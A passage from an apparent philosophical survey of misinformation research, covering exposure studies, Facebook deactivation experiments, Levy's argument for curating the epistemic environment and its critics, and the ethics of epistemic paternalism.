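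Measuring misinformation by counting whole sources overstates the problem, since untrustworthy websites also publish true stories, but it also misses falsehoods in respectable outlets and sources that fact-checkers never caught. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) stresses these omissions in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). For COVID-19 vaccines, researchers have estimated that unflagged misleading content, such as an accurate but misleadingly framed report of a death soon after a vaccination, had 46 times the total impact of everything the fact-checkers flagged. A study that classed government websites as reliable would also have counted the CDC's rewritten page on vaccines and autism as good information.

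Averages also understate how much misinformation the most exposed people see. During the 2016 campaign, 1 percent of Twitter users accounted for 80 percent of exposures to links from dubious websites, and between 2016 and 2019 less than 1 percent of Americans consumed 85 percent of vaccine-sceptical content. On Facebook in 2020 the group was much larger, with 23 percent of users, or about 53 million accounts, receiving nearly 80 percent of the content from untrustworthy sources. For the most exposed 2.5 percent, nearly six million accounts, such sources supplied about 60 percent of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups.

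Budak and colleagues think people in this minority mostly seek the material out. On YouTube in 2020, only 0.4 percent of algorithmic recommendations led to videos from extremist channels, and many of those channels' viewers had subscribed to them or followed links from other sites. This fits Williams's view that people look for support for what they already want to believe. Levy could answer that people naturally subscribe to sources they have learned to trust, and click records don't show whether someone was acting on trust or looking for support.

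Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe, and conditions elsewhere may well be worse. Only 13 percent of the hours Facebook spent finding and dealing with false content in 2020 went to countries other than the United States. The American figures may also be out of date, because Meta ended its third-party fact-checking there in April 2025.

### Whether seeing it changes beliefs

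To find out what people would believe without social media, researchers can pay some users to leave it. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, did this with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who normally spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They randomly assigned 27 percent to receive $150 for deactivating their accounts for the six weeks before the election. The control group received $25 for deactivating for only the first week, so that both groups experienced leaving and the comparison covered the remaining five weeks. During those five weeks, 15 to 20 percent of the $150 group used the platform on a typical day, compared with about 90 percent before the experiment.

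The researchers then tested what participants knew. Leaving Facebook made people worse at telling real recent news from invented events, by 0.098 standard deviations, a little under a fifth of the gap between college graduates and other people. It seemed to make them better at telling true statements from misinformation then in circulation, by 0.042 standard deviations, about a fourteenth of the gap between graduates and others on that measure. The improvement came from participants becoming less likely to believe three false claims: that Hunter Biden's laptop proved his father had taken bribes, that people had cast millions of fraudulent ballots, and that Joe Biden was a paedophile.

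The second result is uncertain. Its p-value of 0.012 would usually count as significant, but the researchers had measured many outcomes, some of which could look significant by chance. After they adjusted for this, the result no longer met the threshold they had set in advance. The combined knowledge score barely changed. Political polarisation and confidence in the election also barely changed, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small effects. Instagram had even smaller effects. People who left Facebook thus appear to have become less informed about the news and perhaps slightly less misinformed.

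For three months around the same election, Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues reduced only the content from untrustworthy sources, cutting it by about 70 percent in some users' feeds and leaving other users' feeds unchanged. They found no measurable change in belief in false claims, the ability to tell true from false or any other outcome. This held even among people who had seen the most of such content, though the estimates for that group are less precise. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political advertisements for six weeks and also detected no effect on political knowledge. Most of the presidential advertisements had targeted the candidates' own supporters, who were already largely persuaded.

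Critics reply that such experiments are bound to miss the most important effects. Rizoiu points out that the experiment cut untrustworthy content by about three posts out of 250 a day for three months, whereas people had formed their attitudes over decades. Meta's emergency measures had already reduced such content for everybody, so the study compared a clean feed with a slightly cleaner one. Participants were volunteers, and twelve of the thirty authors were current or former Meta staff, although the lead academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text.

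Some effects may also be collective. When one person leaves Facebook, their friends can still pass on what they read there, and newspapers and politicians still respond to whatever is popular on it. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues measures Facebook's effect on individual users in a society that still uses it, not its effect on the society as a whole. They acknowledge that removing many people at once could have quite different results.

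Much false belief may come from politicians and television. Budak and colleagues emphasise that most people still get most of their news from television, and that politicians and journalists often spread a falsehood to far more people than saw it online. Someone who had left Facebook in October 2020 could still hear Trump warn of electoral fraud on the evening news.

These replies show that the experiments are compatible with serious harm, but they aren't evidence of it. The finding that most effects of media messages fade quickly weakens the appeal to slow effects, because it makes them unlikely to build up in people who see little misinformation. A buildup is more plausible in the heavily exposed minority. The point about politicians is the strongest of the three, but it suggests that cleaning up social media would be less useful, since the falsehoods would still reach people by other routes.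 Much of Levy's case also still stands, because removing a few posts a day does nothing about imitation institutes and journals, and people who have already learned to distrust doctors will not necessarily start trusting them because their feed has improved.

### Removing false items or raising trust in true ones

Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) use a simple model in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* to argue that if misinformation is rare, distrust of good sources might be the bigger problem. In the model, 5 percent of the news items that simulated people see come from unreliable sources. They accept 30 percent of the unreliable items and 60 percent of the reliable ones, roughly the rates at which participants in experiments accept false and true headlines. The score for the information environment is the number of reliable items people accept minus the number of unreliable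 ones they accept, per 100 items.

Suppose for simplicity that every unreliable item is false and every reliable one is true. Of 100 items, 5 are false and 95 are true. People believe 1.5 of the false items and 57 of the true ones.

| Change | True items believed | False items believed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 1.5 | 55.5 |
| Nobody believes any false item | 57 | 0 | 57 |
| People accept 61% of true items | 57.95 | 1.5 | 56.45 |
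| People accept 62% of true items | 58.9 | 1.5 | 57.4 |

Removing every false item prevents 1.5 false beliefs, while raising acceptance of the other items by two percentage points adds 1.9 true ones. Acerbi and colleagues report that an increase of one point is enough to match the effect of eliminating all belief in misinformation. With the averages used here, the break-even increase is nearer 1.6 points, which is still small.

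They also tried assumptions less favourable to their conclusion. If people accepted 90 percent of misinformation, eliminating it would do about as much good as raising acceptance of reliable news by four or five points. In another version, each false item people accepted made them trust reliable news less, while reliable news made them more sceptical of misinformation. Even when the first effect was a hundred times stronger than the second, a one-point rise in acceptance of reliable news did more good than eliminating belief in misinformation.

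However, the score treats all beliefs as equally important, so believing a true report about a football transfer offsets believing that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Acerbi and colleagues reply that for every dangerous falsehood there could be a reliable item that counters it and does as much good, if accepted, as the falsehood does harm. But the extra 1.9 true beliefs could be about anything, and the model doesn't ensure that the correction reaches the parent who saw the false claim.

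The conclusion also depends on misinformation being a small share of what a person sees, so the model supports it better for the general public than for the heavily exposed minority. If 60 of every 100 items someone sees are false, and they accept those at the same 30 percent rate, removing them would prevent 18 false beliefs. A two-percentage-point rise in acceptance of the 40 true items would add only 0.8 true beliefs.

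Acerbi and colleagues' analysis doesn't compare the cost or feasibility of fighting misinformation and promoting good information. There is some evidence that adding good information can work. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* (Wertz, Babińska and colleagues, 2026) reports 48 field studies that used Instagram advertisements to show verified facts to people who didn't follow the news. Their beliefs became more accurate. Acerbi and colleagues don't recommend abandoning the fight against misinformation, because its low share may partly be the result of that fight. They argue that additional effort would do more good if it went into promoting good information.

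### Misinformation about misinformation

Harris argues that if the sceptics were right, much of what people read about the spread of misinformation would itself be misinformation, which he calls *higher-order misinformation*. He thinks this would make false beliefs more common, because people reasonably treat other people's beliefs as evidence.

A newspaper might report that 45 percent of Americans believe widespread fraud distorted the 2020 election, when most of those who said so were only showing loyalty to their party. A supporter of the losing candidate who had doubted the claim would then learn that nearly half the country, including most people on their own side, apparently believes it. That would be misleading higher-order evidence for the claim. Some doubters would change their minds, bringing the true share of believers a little closer to 45 percent.

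Harris thinks it is too much to expect doubters who exaggerated their own beliefs in surveys to assume that others did the same. They would have to realise that they were taking part in a vast collective pretence, when even academics disagree about how much of it there is. Stolen elections do happen, so other people's suspicions will often seem sincere. Harris also considers the objection that the report tells partisans nothing new, because they already knew what their side says. He replies that some of them were just repeating the candidate or annoying the pollster, and had no idea how many others would give the same answer.

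Exaggeration can also make people too sure of themselves. When Ana and Ben disagreed about the restaurant bill, she had reason to doubt her answer because he was as good at arithmetic as she was. Harris imagines a community considering strict limits on social contact during an epidemic. Some opponents worry about schools and jobs, while others suspect an elite plot, and the press mostly covers the second group. Supporters who conclude that their opponents are conspiracy theorists will see no reason to reconsider, even if the worries about schools are sound.

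People do overestimate how common this behaviour is. *Americans systematically overestimate how many social media users contribute to harmful online behavior* (Hedrih, 2026) summarises studies showing that Americans think 47 percent of Facebook users share false news, whereas only 3 to 8.5 percent produce such content. That supports part of Harris's argument, but it doesn't show that the overestimate leads anyone to believe the false news, and he cites no experiment that measures this. He also warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that opponents can't really mean what they say. People who assume this may wrong their opponents by refusing to take them at their word, and may give too much weight to views that do rest on misinformation.

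## The argument from epistemic pollution to curation

Levy's case for curation doesn't depend mainly on what appears in people's social media feeds. He worries more about sham journals, imitation institutes and exaggerated research, which can mislead people who never see a post from an untrustworthy website. Levy doesn't number the steps of his argument, but it runs roughly like this:

1. The information environment misleads people, because the signs of expertise they rely on no longer match who has it.
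2. Individuals can't correct for this by reasoning more carefully.
3. No person or institution can clean up the environment by acting alone.
4. Some collective measures would improve it.
5. Those measures are morally permissible.
6. So society may take those measures, which is to say that it may curate.

The conclusion follows from step 5 alone, since society may do whatever is permissible. The earlier steps explain why anyone would want to curate, and why the job falls to society rather than to individual readers. Some critics attack step 5 because they think curation wrongs the people it aims to help, but the other steps also have problems.

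### Why people can't fix it one at a time

In 2019 the journalist Cokie Roberts accused historians of exaggerating how many advertisements for abortion services nineteenth-century newspapers carried. She had looked for the advertisements and found none. The newspapers were full of them, but the advertisers used euphemisms that historians recognise and Roberts didn't. Levy uses the case to show that an intelligent person who checks the sources can still get the wrong answer, and can come away more confident than if she had trusted the specialists.

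Levy also cites research finding that teaching critical thinking had only small, short-lived benefits, and surveys in which better-educated Republicans were less likely than other Republicans to accept the consensus on climate change. He suggests that education gives people who already distrust scientists better arguments against them. The survey finding is weaker support for this than it looks, because Levy himself thinks that many survey answers are displays of loyalty. Some better-educated Republicans may just be more aware of which answer their side expects, and they were also more likely to pick the wrong inauguration photograph.

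Step 3 rests on a *collective action problem*, a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but nobody gains by cooperating alone. Suppose each of 100 scientists can hype their findings. A scientist who does so gains 5 points from attention and grants, but every scientist, including that one, loses 0.1 points from reduced public trust. If all 100 hype their findings, each gains 5 points and loses 10. A scientist who stops while the others continue gains nothing and still loses 9.9. So nobody has a reason to stop first, although all would be better off if nobody hyped.

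People who act alone are also easy to pressure. Jeffrey Beall ran his list of questionable publishers alone for about eight years, and there is evidence that pressure from those publishers contributed to his closing it. Some polluters also don't want a clean environment, because they profit from confusion. Levy therefore thinks reducing epistemic pollution will almost certainly take "some degree of coercion", from governments or other institutions that can impose penalties.

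Most of the coercion he has in mind is mild and falls on scientists. For example, universities could refuse to pay the fees of illegitimate journals or to count papers in them towards promotion. He thinks governments could also attach conditions to research funding, but he is more optimistic about self-regulation by scientific bodies. Governments often ignore expert opinion once a question becomes political, and a scientific body that overreaches has power over a much smaller domain.

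Even so, Levy doesn't expect much from his strategies. Distrusted institutions can't easily restore trust, because people will be suspicious of whatever they do to restore it. When Catarina Dutilh Novaes objected that polluters would adapt and fight back, Levy agreed, and said he was "deeply pessimistic" about whether even better strategies than his would make much difference. If Gadsby is right that repetition alone makes people believe things, cleaning up the signs of expertise would also leave that source of false belief in place.

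Pessimism doesn't contradict step 4, which requires only that some measures would help. But it makes step 5 harder to defend, since people asked to accept coercion can reasonably ask how they will benefit. A small benefit may be enough to justify mild measures, such as refusing to pay a sham journal, but it is much less likely to justify a ban.

### Sulphur dioxide and sham journals

An inspector can measure the sulphur dioxide in a power station's chimney whatever they think of coal, but no instrument detects misleading claims. To decide that a paper questioning vaccine safety pollutes the epistemic environment, a regulator usually has to decide whether vaccines are safe, which is the question in dispute. Simpson and Handfield, who favour improving the epistemic environment, accept that any policy for doing so needs an effective way to tell true information or credible sources from the rest.

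Each side can accuse the other of polluting. *The Pollution of the Intellectual Commons* (The Philosophers' Magazine, 2025) accuses academics of inventing clever justifications for political positions they already held. Levy names tobacco companies and climate change deniers. A regulator who had to choose between these lists would be taking a political side.

The contrast with sulphur dioxide is less sharp than this suggests, however. The probe measures how much gas there is, not how much damage it does, and opponents of pollution controls disputed the damage in the 1980s with the help of Edward Krug's soil research. Somebody had to settle that scientific dispute before anyone could treat the gas as a pollutant. After that, regulators could apply one limit to every chimney, whereas each new claim about vaccines may need its own judgement.

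Mistakes are also harder to discover when regulating information than when regulating pollution. If a government sets the limit for sulphur dioxide too high or too low, scientists can still measure lakes and forests and show that it was wrong. A regulator who suppresses a claim may also suppress the evidence that would have exposed the error. *The Censor's Burden* (Joshi 2024) therefore sets a very high standard. Because evidence on complex questions arrives over time, it argues, a censor must be justified in believing both that the claim they are protecting is true and that no future evidence could seriously challenge it. Few censors could meet that standard on a contested empirical question. This objection has less force against labels and disclosure rules, which leave the disputed claim in circulation.

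Defenders of curation can avoid much of the difficulty by judging how a source presents itself instead of what it claims. For example, two people who disagree about whether a drug works can still agree that its maker secretly paid for a publication that looked like an independent journal, because that is a question about contracts and editorial records. The table applies this test to several kinds of suspected pollution.

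| Suspected pollutant | What a regulator has to find out | Does the answer depend on who is right in the dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide from a chimney | The concentration of the gas | No |
| A sham journal | Whether anyone reviewed the papers, and who paid | No |
| Research with a concealed funder | Where the money came from | No |
| A small society that passes for a whole profession | How many members it has, and how it describes itself | No |
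| A television debate that pairs one scientist with one denier | What share of the relevant experts take each side | Partly, because someone must decide who counts as an expert |
| A few genuine studies chosen to mislead | Which other studies exist | Partly, because someone must decide which studies are comparable |
| An honest expert's minority view | Whether the view is wrong | Yes |

The first few kinds of epistemic pollution in the table account for many of Levy's examples, and a neutral rule against them would also bind people who defend orthodox views. Companies that sell effective drugs, for example, have hired ghostwriters. But disclosure separates open sources from disguised ones, not true claims from false ones. Much of the research that tobacco companies funded was sound, and Krug was wrong despite hiding nothing.

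Attempts to judge only the form can also end up judging the content. Levy suggests that Beall may have added Frontiers to his list because one of its journals had published the article questioning the link between HIV and AIDS. Levy recommends that a group of scientists with differing views draw up a list of only the clear cases. Such a list would probably be fair, but it would miss the more skilful polluters.

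### Who would do the judging

Somebody still has to carry out these checks, and Simpson and Handfield doubt that Levy's theory allows for such people. In a 2025 exchange with him in the journal *Episteme*, they agree that changing the environment does more good than training individuals. They compare the problem to obesity, where telling people to have more willpower achieves little if shops sell mostly cheap, addictive food. They call their own position moderate because it allows that some training may help, and Levy's radical because, as they read him, people with bad beliefs are already reasoning well, so there is nothing to gain by helping them reason better.

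Simpson and Handfield object that Levy makes it too easy to count as rational. Levy mentions colonial explorers who dismissed indigenous people's life-saving knowledge of local food, and concludes that people do better when they defer. They reply that the explorers deferred all the time, since no one could have sailed anywhere without trusting other people's knowledge of navigation. The explorers went wrong by trusting only their own group, and a creationist who believes the local preacher over biologists makes the same mistake.

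Simpson and Handfield read Levy as telling novices to go by the outward marks of expertise, such as a professor's title, and not to judge the expert's reasoning, because they will probably judge it badly. But these marks don't help a novice choose between two people who both have them. Simpson and Handfield imagine a member of a doomsday cult whose clever, knowledgeable and charismatic leader has persuaded teachers and lawyers. The leader announces the date on which the world will end and, when it passes, gives a reason why the world will end a year later. The follower, now uneasy, asks another credible person, who says that the world won't end then either and that the follower has joined a cult.

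The follower should stop trusting the leader. The leader's outward marks of expertise haven't changed, and the follower may not understand the astronomy in the new explanation. But the follower can see that the story doesn't make sense, and that someone who changes their whole worldview overnight is probably not a real expert. Simpson and Handfield think people make judgments like this fairly often and fairly well. They argue that if Levy counts these judgments as rational, his position differs little from that of the philosophers he criticises for telling people to think critically.

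Simpson and Handfield also object that people who defer uncritically can't clean up the environment, because making reliable sources the easiest to find takes many decisions about which sources are reliable. One could reply that ordinary believers should defer while the people who improve the environment should be critical. Simpson and Handfield answer that if someone's apparent authority is enough to make deference rational for ordinary believers, it is enough for the improvers too, so Levy has no principled reason to exempt them.

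They argue that a community needs a mix of thinkers, and borrow an idea from research on learning. A diner who always returns to the best restaurant they know will never find a better one, while a diner who always tries somewhere new will eat a lot of bad meals. The best balance between using what is known and exploring depends on what everyone else is doing, so one more questioner is valuable when nearly everyone follows, and one more follower is valuable when everybody questions everything.

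Levy (2025) replied in August, in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, that his critics had badly misunderstood his view, though he accepted part of the blame for a confusing presentation. He says they took him to mean that deference is rational because it helps groups succeed, when his view is that it is rational because testimony is evidence, even when it misleads. He thinks it was almost certainly rational for patients to trust their doctors for most of history, even though doing so probably got them no closer to the truth about which treatments worked.

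Levy also denies recommending uncritical deference. People constantly check whether a speaker seems competent, honest and plausible, and he thinks they acquire this ability through normal development and that training could improve it only marginally. This is his answer to the charge that he agrees with his opponents, since they think good intellectual habits take years of effort to acquire and he thinks most people already have most of what they need. He accepts that nobody should trust apparent experts just because they look the part, and his example is the takeover of the US health department by people who claim expertise but are far out of step with scientists.

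Levy agrees that people in the cult should notice the leader's excuses, but he rejects a general rule of distrusting experts who seem to be making excuses. Climate change deniers apply that rule when they say that scientists switched from "global warming" to "climate change" because the weather had turned cold. Levy thinks a layperson who believes they have caught the experts in a mistake should usually assume the mistake is their own, and should never conclude otherwise without help from others with expertise. He repeats that many people who profess plainly absurd theories don't believe them.

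He also welcomes the mix of thinkers, on the condition that experts challenge one another in the narrow area they know well and defer elsewhere ("good dissent is local dissent").

Levy makes the stronger case about what he meant, although the misreading is understandable because his book did recommend "relatively unquestioning deference". His treatment of the cult is less convincing. The follower can't simply ask an expert, because the leader and the outsider both look like experts to the follower. The follower has to choose between them using their own sense that something is wrong, which Levy tells people to be very slow to trust. His advice would protect many people from climate denial, but it would also keep some people in cults for longer.

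Local dissent also leaves unclear who should run a clean-up. Chemists can say which chemistry journals are shams, but a broadcaster deciding whom to invite, or a search engine ranking health sites, has to compare sources across many fields, and nobody is a specialist in all of them. Simpson and Handfield are right that people making these comparisons must be able to question apparent authorities, including official ones. Curation can still be justified by the weaker claim that individual effort won't correct for pollution well enough, which gives society a reason to train good judges as well as to remove bad sources.

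### Whether curation weakens the consensus

Curation could also damage the evidence Levy most wants people to follow, agreement among experts. Levy grants that a field that shuts out dissenters will appear to agree whether or not its view is true. His critics can use this point against him, because some forms of curation would shut out dissenters.

Suppose a parent thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and then learns that experts agree that it is true. If experts agree on 95 of every 100 true claims of this kind and 20 of every 100 false ones, then 95 of the 115 claims they agree on are true, and the parent's confidence should rise from 50 percent to 83 percent. Now suppose that dissenters can't publish, so experts appear to agree on 80 of the 100 false claims. Then only 95 of the 175 claims they appear to agree on are true, or 54 percent.

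| | Experts agree when the claim is true | Experts agree when the claim is false | Parent's confidence after learning that they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissenters can publish | 95% | 20% | 83% |
| The parent thinks suppression as likely as not | 95% | 50% | 66% |
| Dissenters can't publish | 95% | 80% | 54% |

The loss occurs even when the claim is true. A parent who knows that doctors lose their jobs for questioning a vaccine has less reason to be reassured by doctors' agreement, even if the vaccine is safe and the dissenting doctors were wrong. The middle row matters most in practice, because few people know how a profession treats its dissenters, and suspicion is enough to lower their confidence.

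Social pressure can suppress evidence without a formal ban. In *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure*, Joshi imagines three engineers responsible for a dam that local politicians are proud of. All three know that the materials are good and the structure is sound. One of them also knows that rainfall has been unusually high, another that the spillway is defective, and the third that the outlet pipe has been poorly maintained. If all five facts carry equal weight, together they suggest that the dam will break. But each engineer has two reasons to think it will hold and only one to think it won't. Nobody wants to cast doubt on the project, so they may keep their worries to themselves and all conclude that it is safe.

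Joshi says that the engineers should be less confident that the dam will hold than their own evidence suggests, because they know that the others have a motive to keep quiet. He doesn't say that they should expect it to break. He compares their evidence to a sample of ten marbles, eight blue and two red, drawn from the top of a well-shaken jar of a hundred. The sample is good evidence that most of the marbles are blue, unless the red ones are heavier and tend to sink. If a magnet above the jar pulls the red ones back up, the sample may be fair again.

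Colleagues may penalize a young researcher for doubting the consensus on climate change, but fossil fuel companies and sympathetic politicians have rewarded doubters generously. This is why Winsberg's point about well-funded opponents matters. If pressure alone had produced the agreement, those opponents would probably have found a serious flaw by now. A consensus lacks this protection when nobody has a motive to fund dissent.

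Clark, Jussim and Frey (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, argue that scientists who censor one another often mean to protect other people. A layperson therefore can't rule out suppression just by observing that most scientists are decent.

A defender of curation can reply that people reason imperfectly, so keeping bad evidence from them may do more good than harm. Coates (2024), in *Does it Harm Science to Suppress Dissenting Evidence?*, used a computer model to study how hiding dissent affects scientists. Hiding dissent typically did harm, even when one member of the simulated community was deliberately producing biased evidence. But it helped the scientists reach a correct consensus sooner, which could matter in a pandemic, when officials can't wait. These results may not apply to the public, who read far less of the evidence, but they count against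 a general policy of keeping misleading studies out of scientific journals.

Joshi has since gone further, arguing, on the basis of work by Ava Thomas Wright, that laypeople may trust experts only if the experts respond to objections, including bad ones. Levy (2026) replies in *Social Epistemic Warrant?* that people who can't tell a good objection from a bad one can't tell a good reply from a bad one either, so watching the experts respond wouldn't help them.

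Levy adapts an idea from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. Someone who hears a rumour that a president has died can dismiss it if reporters would certainly have announced the death by now. In the same way, Levy says, a layperson can dismiss an objection to climate science on the ground that experts would have dealt with it by now if it were any good. This works only if experts take up worthwhile objections and change their minds when they should, and if news of a change would reach the public. It wouldn't work for an obscure question such as the date of the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini, because a change in expert opinion might never make the news.

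Levy's reply explains why experts needn't answer every crank in public. But it doesn't justify a consensus that nobody can challenge, since experts can't consider an objection that never reaches them. He accepts that his account plausibly requires ideas to circulate freely, though he thinks it may be compatible with some censorship. A sensible test for any particular measure is therefore whether it keeps evidence from the people who can assess it. Requiring a small medical society to state how many members it has doesn't do that. Refusing academic credit for papers in blacklisted journals might, if a dissenter with real data can't publish them anywhere else.

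This test also complicates Levy's preference for self-regulation. Scientific bodies have narrower powers than governments, but they influence who gets jobs, grants and space in journals, and so whether contrary evidence appears. John Stuart Mill, on whom Joshi draws, thought people "might as well be imprisoned" as lose their livelihood. If a government banned anti-vaccine advertisements, researchers could still publish contrary findings. But if a professional body ended the careers of vaccine sceptics, the public would have much less reason to be persuaded by agreement among the remaining doctors.

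## Epistemic paternalism and its limits

Levy's argument for curation assumes that curating is morally permissible, but curation that improved people's beliefs could still wrong them. Courts keep relevant evidence from jurors to get more accurate verdicts, and few philosophers object. Whether anyone may do the same to the public depends on what makes the practice acceptable in court.

### What counts as epistemic paternalism

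Paternalism means limiting people's choices, without their agreement, for their own good. *Epistemic paternalism* does this to improve their beliefs. Alvin Goldman, a pioneer of social epistemology, introduced the idea in 1991 by questioning the seemingly obvious rule that anyone who controls the evidence on which another person will form a belief should pass on everything relevant when doing so is almost no burden. He argued that withholding relevant evidence is sometimes better, because the other person is then more likely to believe the truth.

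Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, defends a wider practice. As Croce (2018), in *Epistemic paternalism and the service conception of epistemic authority*, sets out the definition, a practice is epistemically paternalistic if it meets three conditions:

1. Interference: it limits someone's freedom to conduct their inquiry however they see fit.
2. No consultation: whoever interferes doesn't ask whether the person wants this, or disregards the answer.
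3. Improvement: the purpose is to make that person epistemically better off, for example by giving them more true beliefs.

The last condition concerns purpose, so an interference that fails to improve anyone's beliefs is still paternalistic. A health department that makes doctors use a statistical model for diagnoses, because doctors trust their own judgment too much, also meets all three conditions, even though it withholds no information.

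Jackson's *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?* gives other cases that a definition based on withholding evidence would miss. A doctor may tell a patient about an illness the patient had asked not to hear about. A lecturer who wants students to accept the simpler of two theories may stress the value of simplicity without mentioning the value of explaining more. The lecturer has hidden no evidence about either theory, but has influenced how the students weigh it.

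The wider definition, by contrast, covers too much. Suppose a student finds a book on the philosophy of mind in a library and changes their views after reading it. The author wanted to improve readers' beliefs and consulted none of them, so the definition would count writing the book as paternalism, which it isn't. Jackson therefore adds that the interference must be intentional and significant, and admits that "significant" is vague. On her version, a fact-check under a post would hardly count, since readers can ignore it, while secretly removing the post would be a clear candidate.

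### The jury

Suppose a man on trial for burglary has earlier convictions for the same crime, and the judge keeps his record from the jurors. The record is relevant, because past burglars are more likely than other people to commit burglary, but jurors may give it far too much weight. Goldman, quoted in Pritchard's *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* (2013), describes such rules as protecting jurors from their own "folly", as parents keep dangerous toys from children.

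Less evidence can produce a better judgment, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the other evidence makes it 60 percent likely that the man is guilty, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and that his record should multiply those odds by 1.5.

| What the jurors do | How likely they think his guilt is | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Hear about the record and weigh it correctly | 69% | None |
| Never hear about it | 60% | 9 points too low |
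| Hear about it and multiply the odds by 10 | 94% | 25 points too high |
| Hear about it and multiply the odds by 2 | 75% | 6 points too high |

The judge is right to exclude the record if jurors exaggerate as badly as in the third row. If they exaggerate only as much as in the last row, they would judge better with the record than without it. Goldman's case therefore depends on how badly jurors misjudge a criminal record, which only research on jurors can settle.

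Courts also keep evidence out for reasons other than accuracy. Pritchard, in *Law*, points out that some rules make verdicts less accurate and exist to protect innocent people from conviction. The orthodox explanation, which Dufraimont describes in *Evidence Law and the Jury*, is that judges must control untrained jurors who lack the competence to evaluate evidence.

The jury is also an odd model for paternalism because the defendant, not the juror, gains most from an accurate verdict. Jackson adds that the judge's main motive is usually moral. A judge who thought that false beliefs would lead jurors to convict the guilty and free the innocent would have much less reason to protect jurors from those beliefs. Jackson thinks this creates a dilemma. If epistemic paternalism requires a purely epistemic motive, it hardly ever happens outside lessons on abstract topics. If mixed motives count,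 it is unclear why it needs a different justification from ordinary paternalism.

Jurors have also, in a sense, agreed to have evidence kept from them. In *Epistemic Paternalism*, Bernal and Axtell (2020) compare them to scientists who run a blinded trial and accept that they won't know which patients received the drug. Both take on a role whose rules keep certain facts from them. Several other features of a jury trial make the exclusion of evidence easier to accept, and only some of them could carry over to the general public.

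| Feature of a trial | Whether it survives when the audience is the whole public |
|---|---|
| Jurors have accepted a role whose rules limit what they hear | No. Nobody signs up to be a member of the public |
| They answer one question, and can read what they like afterwards | No. People use the same information for many questions, and curation has no closing date |
| The rules are written down and public | Yes, if platforms and governments publish their rules and keep to them |
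| Lawyers for both sides know what the judge excluded, and can appeal | Partly. An author can appeal against a removal, but readers can't object to losing a post they never knew about |
| A trained official sees the evidence before excluding it | Partly. Moderators can learn rules, but nobody is trained in every subject that people post about |
| The verdict decides someone else's fate | For some beliefs, such as those about vaccines |

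Publishing the rules and hearing appeals would therefore make curation more like a trial, but they would not secure the audience's agreement or limit the restriction to a single question.

### Why people won't accept help

Ahlstrom-Vij's defence of epistemic paternalism notes that people make systematic errors in reasoning, many of which they could reduce by taking advice or using aids such as diagnostic models. But people overrate their own reasoning, so they can see why others need help but not why they need it themselves. If help is voluntary, the people who need it will tend not to take it, so Ahlstrom-Vij concludes that it is sometimes right to impose it.

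The same overconfidence affects the people who would impose the help. Joshi (2025), in *Science communication, paternalism, and spillovers*, cites Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, in which experts on world politics predicted events no better than laypeople, and the better forecasters were more tentative. Joshi suspects that on complicated policy questions, the people most eager to interfere are among the least qualified to do so.

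Ahlstrom-Vij guards against this with two conditions for justified interference. The *burden-of-proof condition* requires those who interfere to show, from the available evidence, that everyone affected is highly likely to benefit, compared with the alternatives. The *alignment condition* requires that their other reasons, such as moral and practical ones, also support the interference or are neutral. He imagines a government that controls the media and schools so completely that it can remove all misleading information. The citizens' beliefs might improve enormously, but there could be very strong reasons of other kinds against giving any government so much control.

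The burden of proof is harder to meet than it sounds. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues reduced untrustworthy content on Facebook, but this didn't measurably improve users' beliefs, so a platform would need better evidence to justify such a cut as good for its users. Rules that exclude evidence in court don't automatically meet that burden either, since a rule can help most juries and mislead a few.

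Goldman also thought that the person interfering must be an expert. Croce replies that expertise is neither necessary nor sufficient. On Goldman's account, an expert has true answers to the main questions in a field or can find them. Someone who interferes needs to know what will help the people affected, which is a different skill. An immunologist may know a great deal about measles without knowing which facts would mislead a frightened parent.

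### Autonomy and the value of true beliefs

The philosopher Thomas Scanlon raised an objection in 1972, before Goldman wrote. He argued that citizens must be able to recognise a legitimate government's authority "while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous, rational agents", a sentence Yudof uses as an epigraph in *When government speaks*. People who let a government decide which arguments they may hear give up part of their own judgment. Scanlon concluded that a government may not restrict speech on the ground that it would give its audience false beliefs.

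Goldman disagreed, but accepted that a justification must consider how powerful the controller is, how much it controls and what rights citizens have. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that Scanlon was concerned with governments that suppress what citizens say, which is very different from most epistemic paternalism. Its purpose, he says, is to create an environment in which people can more easily form informed beliefs. That is a good answer for diagnostic models, which don't stop anyone from speaking, but a weak one where a government orders platforms to remove posts, since that is the kind of case Scanlon had in mind.

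Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, asks what justifies interfering with people to improve their beliefs. One answer is that better beliefs improve people's lives. But then epistemic paternalism is just a form of ordinary paternalism, which sometimes favours worse beliefs. Drug campaigns in the United States have suggested that marijuana creates "crazed killers" and that crack is instantly addictive. If such falsehoods kept people healthy, a paternalist who cared only about well-being could not object to them for being false. Placebos raise the same problem, since Bullock thinks they work by deceiving the patient.

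The other answer is that true beliefs are valuable in themselves. Bullock tests this by imagining someone who plays physics lectures to a sleeping person to teach them quantum mechanics, a subject the sleeper has no interest in and will never use. Most people would think the sleeper has a right to complain, even if the method worked. The intruder has violated the sleeper's *personal sovereignty*, their authority over decisions that mainly affect them. Bullock thinks knowledge for its own sake is rarely, if ever, important enough to outweigh this authority.

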